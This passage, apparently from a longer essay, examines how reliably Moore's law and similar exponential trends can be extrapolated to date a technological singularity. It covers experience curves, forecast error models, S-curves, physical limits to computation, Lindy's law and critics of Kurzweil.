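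They tested the two rules, along with several others, on 62 technologies, including transistors, memory chips, aluminium and beer, using records that covered 10 to 39 years. For each year in a record, they fitted every rule to the earlier data alone, used it to predict later costs, and compared the predictions with the actual costs. Wright's law produced the best forecasts, but the time trend was close behind. Over long periods, the time trend did slightly worse, by a margin at the edge of statistical significance. A rule that combined time and production fitted past costs well but predicted later ones so badly that they left it out of the final comparison.

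The near-tie has an algebraic explanation, which Devendra Sahal gave in 1979. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, starting from x₀:

x = x₀ × e^(gt), so t = (1/g) × ln(x/x₀)

Substituting this expression for t in the time trend gives

c = c₀ × (x/x₀)^(−m/g)

which is Wright's law with w = m/g. A technology whose cost falls exponentially with time while its production grows exponentially will obey both rules at once, and no amount of data from such a period can show which one is the cause. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. When they calculated w from m and g, it closely matched the value they got by fitting Wright's law directly.

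Wright's law and the time trend make different predictions when the growth rate of production changes. Suppose cumulative production has been doubling every three years and cost has been halving every six. If production speeds up until the cumulative total doubles every 18 months, Wright's law predicts that cost will halve every three years, while the time trend still predicts six. If annual production instead stays constant, the cumulative total grows ever more slowly in percentage terms. Wright's law then predicts that the next halving of cost will take 13 years and the one after that 52, while the time trend still predicts six years for each.

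Wright's law therefore can't give a date by itself. It gives the cost at a given level of production, so a forecaster has to predict separately when production will reach that level. The time trend seems to avoid this step, but it may have worked on past data only because production happened to grow at a steady rate.

### Armoured cars and bombers

To separate the two causes, researchers need a period in which production did not grow exponentially. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used American arms production during the Second World War, when orders rose steeply and then fell, often before the war ended. In peacetime, falling prices attract buyers, so production may rise because costs fell rather than the reverse. In wartime the criterion was "not low costs but victory", as an army review board wrote in 1943, and the armed forces ordered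 what they needed to fight.

Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Output reached 400 a month by September and had fallen sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed for each car kept falling more or less continuously. If that labour had depended on the rate of production, it should have risen when output fell. It could still have depended on the total number of cars made so far or on the passage of time, and one product is not enough evidence to tell which.

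Lafond and colleagues therefore combined hundreds of products and estimated both effects in one equation:

c = c₀ × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

Here Z is experience, b is the effect of experience, and a is the effect of time. Experience is measured by cumulative production, which includes an allowance for pre-war output in two of the three datasets. In the labour data, mostly from aircraft plants, the hours per unit fell by about 6.6 percent a month. Experience accounted for 4.4 percentage points of this and time for the other 2.2. The table gives the results for all three datasets.

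| Data | Measure of cost | Average fall per month | Share due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | Labour hours per unit | 6.6% | 33% |
| 523 military products | Cost per unit, early and late in the war | 0.8% | 60% |
| Seven branches of the War Department | Contract prices | 0.8% | 54% |

The researchers concluded that experience and time contributed about equally, and repeated this in the journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022). Their estimates are more robust for labour than for contract prices. When they let each War Department branch have its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, although the uncertainty was too large to rule out their original figure. The same check did not change the labour results. The results also depend on how much experience manufacturers had before the war, which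 the researchers had to estimate, but they found no plausible estimate that raised the share due to time above about 70 percent.

The wartime results may not carry over to chips. American factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs during the war, whereas chip makers replace theirs every few years. The researchers also had no monthly figures for research spending on each product, so they could not separate its effect from those of time and experience. The share of progress due to time also depended on spending, because it includes everything unrelated to making that particular product, such as ideas from other industries, which somebody had to pay for.

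Even so, if chips behaved like the average of these products, half of their improvement would come from experience. If production stopped growing, chips would keep improving but more slowly, and a two-year doubling time would gradually lengthen towards four years. The wait for a ten-million-fold improvement would then approach 93 years instead of 47.

### Can competition make the effort predictable?

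A defender of the fixed doubling time can accept all of this. Companies keep spending because any that stop will lose customers to rivals, so the trend, as Moore put it, "sort of drives itself". IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* describes the same pressure but argues that nothing about the law was inevitable. Vinge had made a similar argument about the race to build superhuman machines, which Fisher and Severini call a "competition explosion". They add that belief in transformative AI itself creates pressure to be first. If rivalry makes people's choices predictable, a forecaster can treat the growth as fixed without claiming that it is independent of those choices.

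This is the best argument for projecting the trend, and some evidence supports it. The number of chip researchers rose for four decades, through several recessions, and production grew roughly exponentially in almost all of the 62 technologies that Nagy and colleagues studied. But they could include only technologies with at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost and production. A product that failed early would not have left that much data, so their collection probably makes steady growth look more common than it is.

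To hold the doubling time at two years, competition also has to make the number of researchers grow as fast as research productivity falls, which is nearly 7 percent a year on the figures from Bloom and colleagues. Under the same assumptions as before, if the number of researchers grew by only 3 percent a year, the doubling time would lengthen towards four and a half years. Even if every company competed as hard as it could, the forecast would fail if their revenue or the supply of engineers grew too slowly.

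The trend could also fail if too few companies were competing. Three remain at the leading edge of chip-making, and if one or two dropped out, those left could choose a slower and more profitable pace, as IBM did while its patents protected it. Governments can also change the pace, as they did for memory chips through trade disputes and for telecommunications through deregulation.

Finally, companies compete over what their customers want, which may not be the quantity a forecaster is tracking. Kelly gives the example of digital cameras. For about a decade, manufacturers raced to put more pixels on a sensor, and the number grew exponentially. Then buyers decided that their pictures were sharp enough and began to care about speed and performance in low light, so manufacturers competed over those instead.

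## How far ahead can an exponential trend be projected?

Competition may keep chip companies spending, but forecasters still have to decide how far ahead to extend a past growth rate. One approach is to keep extending the trend and estimate the likely error of each forecast from how irregular the trend has been. Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived a formula for that error in *How predictable is technological progress?* and tested it on dozens of technologies.

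### A trend with error bars

Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. On the deterministic assumption, y changes by the same amount every year. Real costs are less regular, and forecasters have usually dealt with this by fitting a straight line to y and treating each year's departure from the line as temporary. After a bad year, they expect the cost to be back on the line the next. Farmer and Lafond instead treated y as a *random walk with drift*:

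y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended. If a trade dispute sets the industry back a year, under this model we should not expect it to make up the lost year.

The forecast is the latest value plus the estimated drift multiplied by the number of years ahead, τ. It can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, which contributes K²τ to the expected squared error. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only m yearly changes, and any mistake in it repeats every year, which contributes K²τ²/m. Together they give

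expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

A longer record reduces only the second term. The forecaster also has to estimate K from the record, which makes the error somewhat larger when the record is short.

An invented example shows the size of these errors. Suppose computing power has doubled every two years for 30 years, with yearly shocks of 0.2 in log units, so that a typical year ends about 20 percent above or below where the trend would have put it. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the expected squared error is 0.04 × (20 + 400/30), or 1.33. The standard error is the square root of that, 1.15, which is a factor of about 3.2 in computing power (e^1.15). Since two-year doubling adds 0.35 log units a year, the same error moves the date when computing power reaches a given level by 3.3 years. About 95 percent of outcomes should fall within two standard errors of the forecast, which is a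 factor of 10 in computing power or nearly seven years in the date, in either direction.

Farmer and Lafond tested their method on historical records of 66 technologies, keeping the 53 that had clearly improved. At every possible date, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes, forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Across 6,391 forecasts, the errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. Shocks tend to come in runs, with one bad year making another more likely, and a version of the model that allows for this matched the errors well. The table applies both versions to the invented example.

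| Years ahead | Standard error if shocks are independent | Standard error if shocks come in runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | factor of 2.1, or 2.1 years | factor of 2.7, or 2.8 years |
| 20 | factor of 3.2, or 3.3 years | factor of 4.8, or 4.5 years |
| 40 | factor of 6.9, or 5.6 years | factor of 14, or 7.6 years |

The invented numbers are close to real ones. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor halved about every 17 months over 38 years, with yearly shocks of 0.24. If the shocks are independent, a forecast 20 years ahead has a standard error of 2.7 years. Memory chips were more erratic, with shocks of 0.38 and a standard error of 4.7 years. Across the whole collection, technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily.

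These errors are smaller than a critic of Moore's law might expect. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold mistake about the brain's computing power would move the predicted date by 20 years. If the growth of computing behaves like a random walk with a stable drift, forecasters who gave a single year were not wrong to extrapolate, but they should have given a range of a decade or two.

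The test was easier than real forecasting because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, which a forecaster partway through could not have known. One was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Progress also tended to be slightly slower than predicted at long horizons. This tendency was not statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead, and few records were long enough to test it well at longer horizons. Kurzweil's 2005 forecast of a singularity in 2045 extended twice as far ahead as the longest forecasts in the main test.

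### When the rate itself changes

The model assumes that the drift stays the same. In the invented example, 30 years of data narrow the doubling time to between about 1.8 and 2.2 years. The speed of Intel's desktop processors on single tasks varied more than that. By Flamm's measurements, it doubled every 18 months in the late 1990s and every 4.4 years after 2005.

Suppose the same slowdown happens in the example, and five years into the forecast the doubling time lengthens from two years to 4.4. After 20 years, computing power has doubled 5.9 times instead of ten. It is 17 times lower than predicted and will reach the predicted level 18 years late. In the model, the chance that random shocks alone would cause so large a shortfall is less than 1 percent if the shocks are independent and about 3.5 percent if they come in runs. A single slowdown of a size already seen in computing can therefore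 cause a larger error than 20 years of random shocks probably would.

Farmer and Lafond knew that trends sometimes break, but they did not model breaks explicitly. Any breaks in their records added to the forecast errors they measured, and they concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to prevent forecasting in general. Some of the error they attributed to runs of shocks may have come from changes in the trend's rate. To match the forecast errors, they had to assume a much stronger correlation between successive shocks than the records showed on average (0.63 against 0.25 on their scale), although they warned that such short records give poor estimates of this correlation.

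Their conclusion is about an average technology, but forecasters usually know something about the specific technology they are forecasting. In 2000, engineers could see that they would soon be unable to lower transistor voltages any further. This was good evidence that the trend in clock speeds would soon break, and it wasn't in the data on past clock speeds. Using a different rule of thumb doesn't help much either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production, as in Wright's law. When one rule predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, by a similar amount.

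### An S-curve looks like an exponential until late

Some breaks happen because growth is approaching a ceiling. The standard equation for this is the logistic curve:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, t₀ is the date when X reaches half the ceiling, and α is the initial growth rate. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the curve is almost exactly the exponential M × e^(α(t − t₀)). That exponential is higher than the S-curve by a factor of 1 / (1 − X/M). It is about 11 percent higher when X is a tenth of the ceiling, and twice as high when X is half the ceiling.

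A gap of 11 percent is hard to see in real data, and in the invented example it is about half the size of a typical yearly shock. Yet a quantity at a tenth of its ceiling has only 3.3 doublings left. If it doubled every two years at the start, it will go from a tenth to nine-tenths of the ceiling in under 13 years, growing ninefold while the exponential grows about 80-fold. A good exponential fit is therefore poor evidence either way about whether a ceiling is near.

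Theodore Modis, a physicist and futurist who had reviewed Kurzweil's book for a forecasting journal, tried to show that the ceiling was near. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) starts from the claim that all natural growth follows S-curves. Kurzweil had written that computing was approaching the "knee" of its exponential, where growth begins to transform society. Modis pointed out that an exponential has no knee, because the place where it seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the graph. But he was willing to define the knee as the point at which growth starts to have a serious effect on society. He thought this could not happen below about a tenth of the ceiling, just as a seedling under a tenth of its final height can still easily be eaten by rabbits. By about 13 percent of the ceiling, an S-curve is visibly different from an exponential. So if computing was at its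 knee and still looked exponential, it could grow only about another seven- to fourteenfold.

Modis's argument would have failed if applied in 1985. Personal computers were already changing offices that year, when Intel launched a processor with 275,000 transistors. The argument would have predicted a limit of fourteen times that number, just under 4 million, but the Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million. Modis could answer that the effect on society in 1985 was not yet serious enough to count, but then his rule depends on a judgement that anyone can adjust afterwards.

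Modis also fitted an S-curve to the number of transistors in microprocessors. He required the curve to level off by the late 2020s, so its ceiling did not come from the data. He based the remaining growth on Moore's expectation of three more generations of chips, which would multiply the number by eight at most. The number in Nvidia's AI processors grew by a factor of 13.6 between 2016 and 2025, or about seven if one counts a single piece of silicon instead of a joined pair. This makes the eightfold limit look too low, but it does not refute his curve, because he plotted a different kind of chip. Modis added that the doubling time had lengthened from one year to 18 months and then to two years, as it would on an S-curve, but the 18 months was House's figure and was never a stage between Moore's two.

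### Where Kurzweil and Modis disagreed

In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil said he had made the same point about S-curves himself. In his theory, one technology succeeds another, so a limit on transistors per chip would not limit computing as a whole. He also objected to most of Modis's examples, which included car accidents, AIDS deaths and American economic output, because his law covers only information technologies. For those, he said, the measure to follow is calculations per second per constant dollar, and by his account its growth had never slowed.

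Modis had anticipated part of this, arguing that a series of S-curves can itself follow a larger S-curve, as the discovery of the stable chemical elements did. Those discoveries came in four waves over three centuries and then ended. Kurzweil called this irrelevant, but in the same reply he calculated a ceiling of his own from the matter and energy that computation requires, with "trillions fold improvement yet to go". Both therefore accepted that growth must end, but they disagreed about when. Modis estimated that computing had about three or four doublings left, whereas a trillionfold improvement takes about 40 doublings, or 80 years at two years each.

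Modis's ceilings on internet use, another of his examples, were far too low. He wrote that use had already levelled off at 72 percent of the population in the United States, that it would not rise much above 67 percent in the European Union, and that it would reach a ceiling of 33 percent in the rest of the world within ten years. By the early 2020s roughly nine in ten Americans and Europeans were online, as were about two-thirds of all people, so use in the rest of the world had also passed his ceiling. Modis did expect a new wave of growth in poorer countries after about a decade of slow growth. Kurzweil objected more simply that the number of people doing anything must level off because there are only so many people, while the amount of data that a dollar can send has no such limit.

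The ceiling of an S-curve is hard to estimate from the early part of the curve. Modis fitted one S-curve to world population since 1900, and it levels off at no more than about ten billion. He fitted another to population over the past two thousand years, and it levels off at 1.75 trillion. Both fits looked good, but the second ceiling is more than 170 times the first.

Vernor Vinge, who also commented on the chapter, thought the critical question was how much computing and software would be enough for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress would get that far. A ceiling on computing would prevent superhuman intelligence only if it were lower than the amount required. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought roughly an eleventh of the 10¹⁵ operations per second that Carlsmith thought more likely than not enough to do what a brain does. Even if progress stopped at 14 times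 the 2025 level, $1,000 would eventually buy that much computing, though most of what Kurzweil predicted for the decades afterwards would be ruled out.

### What physics allows, and what silicon allows

Kurzweil's appeal to physics raises the question of how much computation is possible at all. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that every logical operation must use up a minimum amount of energy. Rolf Landauer of IBM later showed that the minimum applies only to operations that lose information. Erasing one bit in a computer at temperature T releases at least

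k × T × ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a one-kilowatt computer could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²³ bits per second. An operation that turns each possible input into a different output, such as changing every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0, loses nothing and need not release any heat in principle. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could do all its work with operations of this reversible kind. Landauer's principle therefore limits computers that discard information, as today's do, and sets no final limit on computing.

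Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, looked for limits that no design could avoid. Quantum mechanics sets the shortest time in which a system with energy E can change from one distinguishable state to another, so a computer with that energy can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise this limit, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly. Lloyd calculated a limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for one kilogram of matter, counting all the energy in its mass (E = mc²).

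A one-kilogram machine that performed 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 119 doublings to reach the physical limit Lloyd calculated, or nearly 240 years at two years each. Lloyd did not expect anyone to reach this limit easily, since almost all of the energy in an ordinary computer is in the mass of its particles. He also did not think the trend would continue just because physics permits it, and he called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature".

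The most generous limit comes from cosmology. Distant galaxies are receding at an accelerating rate, so a civilisation can reach only part of the universe, and the energy it brings home weakens on the way as space expands. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman estimated that it could collect at most 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. Given the minimum energy needed to process a bit at the lowest temperature such a universe allows, that is enough for about 10¹²⁰ bits in the whole of the future. They concluded that no civilisation could keep up Moore's law for more than 600 years, which is 400 doublings at 18 months each and multiplies computing power by about 10¹²⁰.

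None of these limits would stop a singularity in 2045, and Kurzweil was right that physics leaves enormous room. But a limit on all possible computers is little help in forecasting the next 20 years of chips. Silicon has much tighter limits. Its atoms form a repeating pattern about half a nanometre across. Suppose manufacturers kept doubling density by shrinking a part that is now 20 nanometres wide. Each doubling would make the part about 30 percent narrower. After ten doublings, which would take 20 years at two years each, it would be 0.6 nanometres wide, hardly more than one repeat of the pattern. Leaking current would cause trouble well before then.

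Lloyd noted that two more decades of growth at the usual rate would lead to computers that store and process information on single atoms. Those two decades ended in about 2020, and commercial chips still use many atoms for every transistor. Density fell behind the projection while the ultimate limits were still more than a hundred doublings away.

*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reviews limits on manufacturing, energy, space, algorithms, and the effort of designing and checking a chip. Markov distinguishes loose limits, which real machines are nowhere near, from tight ones. He notes that engineers have got around some limits that once seemed fundamental, but he also suggests that the difficulties of new technologies may be signs of limits nobody has identified yet. A forecaster who expects stacked circuits or some other successor to continue the trend is therefore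 relying on machines whose tight limits are still unknown.

### Predictions that the end was near

Predictions of the end of Moore's law have often been too early, including Moore's own. According to Modis, Moore expected in 1995 that there would be five more generations of chips, which at two to three years each would have run out between 2005 and 2010. He later put the end at around 2015 but still expected three more generations. Kurzweil expected the end before 2020. Yet TSMC was still bringing out denser chips at the end of 2025.

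Chips have kept getting denser, so these predictions were wrong if they meant that density would stop increasing. If they meant only that density would stop doubling on schedule, Moore's date of 2015 was only a year off, because the regular two-year doubling ended in 2014. Both sides can therefore claim to have been right, defenders by citing each new generation of chips and critics by citing how long it took.

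The false alarms suggest that outsiders, and even Moore, could not predict when the growth would end from the obstacles they knew about. An obstacle usually blocks one method, and the industry has often found another, though nobody restored the old growth in clock speeds. A forecaster can reasonably discount the next announcement that Moore's law is dead, but would be wrong to conclude from the false alarms that the growth is assured for another 40 years.

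### Can a trend's age predict how long it will last?

A trend's age may be some guide to when it will end, even if the graph and the known obstacles are not. The blogger Scott Alexander made this argument about AI in May 2026 in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on Astral Codex Ten ("sigmoid" is another word for an S-curve). He agreed that all exponentials eventually level off, but thought that people who say so tend to assume the levelling-off will start at once. The United Nations kept forecasting that falling birth rates were about to stabilise, and energy forecasters kept expecting the growth of solar power to stall. Early in 2026 a team from the Wharton business school took data on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete and fitted it with curves that level off. The next system released was well above their forecast.

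Alexander thought that the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. For anyone who doesn't, he proposed Lindy's law, the rule that a process will on average go on for about as long as it already has. The reasoning is that an observer is unlikely to have arrived at a special moment. Suppose a trend is a years old, and the observer is equally likely to have arrived at any point in its life. Then

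chance that it lasts at least s more years = a / (a + s)

Alexander dated the present era of AI progress from 2019. If the trend's age, a, is seven years, it has an even chance of lasting seven more, and the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22 percent, the figure Alexander gave. Seven years is the median remaining life. The average is infinite because the formula gives very long lives enough probability. A 90 percent interval for the remaining life runs from about four months to 133 years.

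The rule corrects the habit of assuming that a trend must be nearly over because it has already lasted a long time. But its main assumption, that we are observing the trend at a random point in its life, is doubtful. People start arguing about a trend when it has become impressive, which may well be late. Nobody has shown that the lifetimes of exponential trends follow the distribution that the formula requires. Alexander's list of mistaken forecasts is also one-sided, since one could make a similar list of trends that people extended for too long, including clock speeds. His own essay contains an example, the air speed record, which rose through three or four generations of engines, from propellers to ramjets, and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody was willing to pay for the next generation.

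Forecasters also know too much about chips to rely on Lindy's law. In 2003, the clock speeds of Intel's processors had been rising for about 32 years, so the law would have put the chance that they would stop rising within a year at 1 in 33, even though engineers already knew about the problem with voltages. Alexander would presumably agree that the law is the wrong rule here, since he recommends it only where nobody understands the process.

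The answer Lindy's law gives also depends on when the trend is taken to have begun. In 2005 Kurzweil needed the growth of computing to last another 40 years. If it started with the calculating machines of about 1900, it was 105 years old, and its chance of lasting until 2045 was 105/145, or 72 percent. If it started with Fairchild's transistor of 1959, the chance was 53 percent. If it started in 1975, when Moore changed the doubling time to two years, the chance was 43 percent. Even the start date most favourable to Kurzweil leaves more than a one-in-four chance that the trend would end before 2045. Standard errors of six to eight years, as in the invented example, don't include that risk, because they assume that the trend continues.

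## Why do critics object to this assumption above the others?

The date of a singularity depends on whether computing power keeps doubling until 2045, how much computing a brain does, and whether computing power yields intelligence. Critics tend to bring up Moore's law first. In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) listed the objections that his 1999 book had provoked, beginning with the end of Moore's law, followed by the slow progress of software, the complexity of the brain, and abilities that no program could reproduce. The best-known critics disagree about which of these objections matters most, and some accept Moore's law entirely.

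### Extending a curve in time and to other fields

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's date in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article in *MIT Technology Review*. In passages reprinted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), they wrote that the law of accelerating returns is an assertion that past rates of progress predict future ones, not a physical law, and that such laws "will work until they don't". They thought software was a bigger problem than hardware, because running existing programs faster would not bring about a singularity, and writing cleverer ones would require a scientific understanding of human cognition that researchers had barely begun to acquire.

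Allen and Greaves expected this understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. Their main example was the brain, and in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), they thought the software could come from understanding the brain, copying one, or building an equivalent from scratch, and considered all three unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts objects that they gave no measure of how fast the research was moving or how far it had to go, both of which are needed to judge whether 34 years is enough.

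In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) objected that believers in the singularity extend Moore's law too far. Chip engineers had never denied that the trend would run into physical limits, he wrote, but believers projected it indefinitely and then applied it to biology and the study of the mind. One of his examples was a device for sending signals from the brain to a computer, which carried 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006. Enthusiasts concluded that it would be as fast as speech by 2020. Those two measurements imply that the rate doubled every 11 months, which would have brought it to 1.4 million bits a minute by 2020. Nordmann pointed out that users had to concentrate hard to send each bit, and that making this easier would require knowing much more about how thoughts relate to processes in the brain.

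Nordmann also denied that technology as a whole was accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aircraft and antibiotics, and an 80 percent fall in child mortality. He thought the inventions of his own lifetime had made much less difference. This is a reasonable answer to Kurzweil's claim that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, but it is not evidence about chips, because computing power could keep doubling even if every other technology stopped improving.

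### Critics who accept Moore's law

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh (2016) accepted that the number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since 1975, and he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. But he doubted that its intelligence would then grow exponentially. He argued that speed alone is not enough, since a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He also argued that a system can get better at a task without getting better at improving itself. The deep-learning systems of 2016 had become much better at recognising speech, but people had made all the improvements to the learning method.

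Walsh also thought that the gains from self-improvement might shrink. If the first redesign makes a machine 50% more intelligent, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the machine will never be more than twice as intelligent as it was at the start. Some problems also get harder faster than computers improve. If solving a problem with *n* parts takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer twice as powerful can handle only one more part in the same time. Programs can often avoid the worst cases by approximating, but Walsh noted that approximation has limits.

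Edward Felten, a computer scientist, made a similar argument from chess in an early 2018 post for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. The ratings of chess programs had risen almost linearly for more than 30 years, although both hardware and algorithms had improved exponentially. He asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that a machine's rate of improvement was proportional only to the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence would then grow roughly as *T* log *T* over a time *T*, barely faster than a straight line, and there would be no explosion.

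The chess example is weaker than it looks because the Elo rating scale is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, so a program whose rating rises linearly improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Walsh made the general point that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on how one measures it. The chess record can't settle the matter until someone shows which scale is relevant to designing machines. Felten himself said that nobody could know whether machine design resembles chess, and he put the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion.

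Stanford University's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010) reports that Moore himself told IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that a technological singularity was unlikely ever to occur.

### Objections to the certainty

John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, complained in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) that Kurzweil's predictions were too loosely worded to be proved wrong. One example was Kurzweil's claim in 2005 that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, the claim was false. If it meant only that phones and other small devices would do the work of computers, they were already doing so in 2005. Kurzweil judged that 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 were entirely correct and another 13 were "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. Counting those 13 raised his score from 82 to 94 percent.

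Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, had volunteers assess the same book's predictions. They found the predictions surprisingly good but Kurzweil's own assessment of them very inaccurate, and they thought this inaccuracy cast some doubt on his later forecasts.

Rennie had a more specific complaint about Moore's law. Neuroscientists and AI researchers had told Kurzweil that nobody knew how to reverse-engineer the brain, which he expected people to do by 2029. By Rennie's account, Kurzweil answered this objection about neuroscience with a trend in hardware, saying that Moore's law and accelerating technology would overcome such obstacles.

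Fisher and Severini classify the participants by what they predict and how certain they are. "Strong transformationalists" such as Vinge and Kurzweil think AI will inevitably transform society, while "weak" ones such as Bostrom think it probably will. Weak sceptics such as Modis also extrapolate long trends but reach different conclusions. Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can make meaningful forecasts so far ahead.

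Fisher and Severini argue that the transformationalists must show that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that historical patterns persist over the long term, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. If these claims were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be only 51 percent. The strong version requires certainty about all three. Fisher and Severini think such questions may never be fully answerable. That goes too far for the growth of computing, because anyone can measure a doubling time and see whether it has changed.

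| Critic | Main objection | What the objection targets |
|---|---|---|
| Allen and Greaves | Past rates hold only until they stop, and better software requires an understanding of cognition | The fixed doubling time, but mainly the step from computing power to intelligence |
| Nordmann | Believers extend Moore's law indefinitely and apply it to unrelated fields | The fixed doubling time and its use outside computing |
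| Rennie | Loose wording protects the predictions, and Moore's law serves as an answer to unrelated objections | The claim that hardware determines the date |
| Walsh | A faster machine may be neither more intelligent nor able to improve itself | The step from computing power to intelligence, and the intelligence explosion |
| Felten | Exponential growth in computing may bring only linear gains | The intelligence explosion |
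| Fisher and Severini | Long-range forecasts depend on beliefs about history that nobody can prove | The claim of inevitability |

### Why Moore's law comes up so often

All of these critics discuss Moore's law, but only Nordmann, Allen and Greaves directly dispute the projection of its growth rate. The law gets so much attention partly because forecasters use it to date the singularity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes a 2009 conversation between its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson could find no reason in principle why people could not build machines that would build still smarter ones. But Yudkowsky expected this in one to ten decades, and Aaronson thought a few thousand years more reasonable. Allen and Greaves also accepted that a singularity might happen one day. Critics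 like these have an obvious reason to object to the calculation that puts it in this century. But this can't explain the objections of Walsh and Felten, who doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen at all.

Moore's law also has far more data behind it than the other premises. MIRI wrote in its 2013 post that it knew of no software trend, except possibly in chess, that had been as steady over several decades. Critics can check a forecast about chips against the record, but they have no comparable record of how much intelligence a given amount of computing produces. This difference explains why they discuss the law, but not why they would reject it, since good data should make a premise harder to attack.

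Armstrong and colleagues explain why a long record may not be enough. They call Moore's law a highly successful "non-causal model", one that extends a pattern without an account of what produces it. Such a model is hard to test because its assumptions are unstated. They therefore imagine that history had gone slightly differently and ask whether the pattern would still have appeared. The economist Robin Hanson's forecast of an AI revolution, which he based on the timing of earlier revolutions such as farming and industry, did badly on this test because those revolutions could easily have happened at other times.

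Moore's law did much better on this test. They found it hard to think of anything that would reliably have broken the law while technological civilisation survived, except perhaps the absence of a free market. But passing the test is not enough for a law that has to supply a date, because the test leaves the doubling time open, as does Kelly's argument for an inevitable course.

Critics also object to the claim of inevitability, which makes the argument more provocative than an ordinary forecast. Nordmann thought that visions of the singularity distracted people from problems that technology was already causing. Fisher and Severini argue that doubting that AI will inevitably transform society leaves governments and companies more room to influence the transformation. Other critics have accused Kurzweil of making a religious argument. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces his interest in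 future technology to the death of his father, who he is certain will return. His motives help explain why critics react so strongly, but they do not affect how fast chips will improve.

Visible failures only partly explain why critics single out this assumption. Tuomi attacked Moore's law in 2002, before clock speeds stopped rising around 2003 or 2004, and Kurzweil wrote his 2005 book partly to answer critics who said the law would end. The failures made an existing objection more convincing.

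Finally, arguing about chips can distract from the step from computing power to intelligence, which nobody has measured. A forecast may contain a century of hardware data and only a few paragraphs on software, and the precise graph can make the whole argument look precise. A critic who disputes only the graph challenges the forecast's best-supported point. Of the five explanations, the need for a date best fits Allen and Greaves. The missing measurement explains most of what Walsh and Felten say, and also why Allen and Greaves considered software the bigger problem.

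### Does Kurzweil's reply rescue the law?

A week later, Kurzweil answered Allen and Greaves's objection that his law was not a physical law. He replied that most scientific laws aren't either, and that they result from many events at a finer level. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the gas very precisely. He argued that individual technology projects are likewise unpredictable, but that the overall growth of price-performance can be predicted.

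A gas is predictable because it contains an enormous number of molecules that move almost independently. The average of *N* independent quantities typically varies by a fraction of about 1/√*N*, which is one part in a hundred billion for 10²² molecules but 10 percent for a hundred research projects. Chip projects are also not independent, since manufacturers shared a roadmap and many suppliers, and the same voltage problem affected all of them at about the same time.

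Kurzweil also complained that Allen had confused one technology with the long-term trend in computing, the same defence he made against Modis. When vacuum tubes neared their limits in the 1950s, he wrote, the pressure to find a replacement grew. But Allen and Greaves had explicitly criticised the law of accelerating returns, not just Moore's law. Pressure to find a replacement also does not guarantee that one will arrive on time, as the clock speeds show. The broader claim still has to fit the data on computing in general, and Kurzweil's forecast of how much computing $1,000 would buy around 2023 was far too high.

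### Steady work and insight

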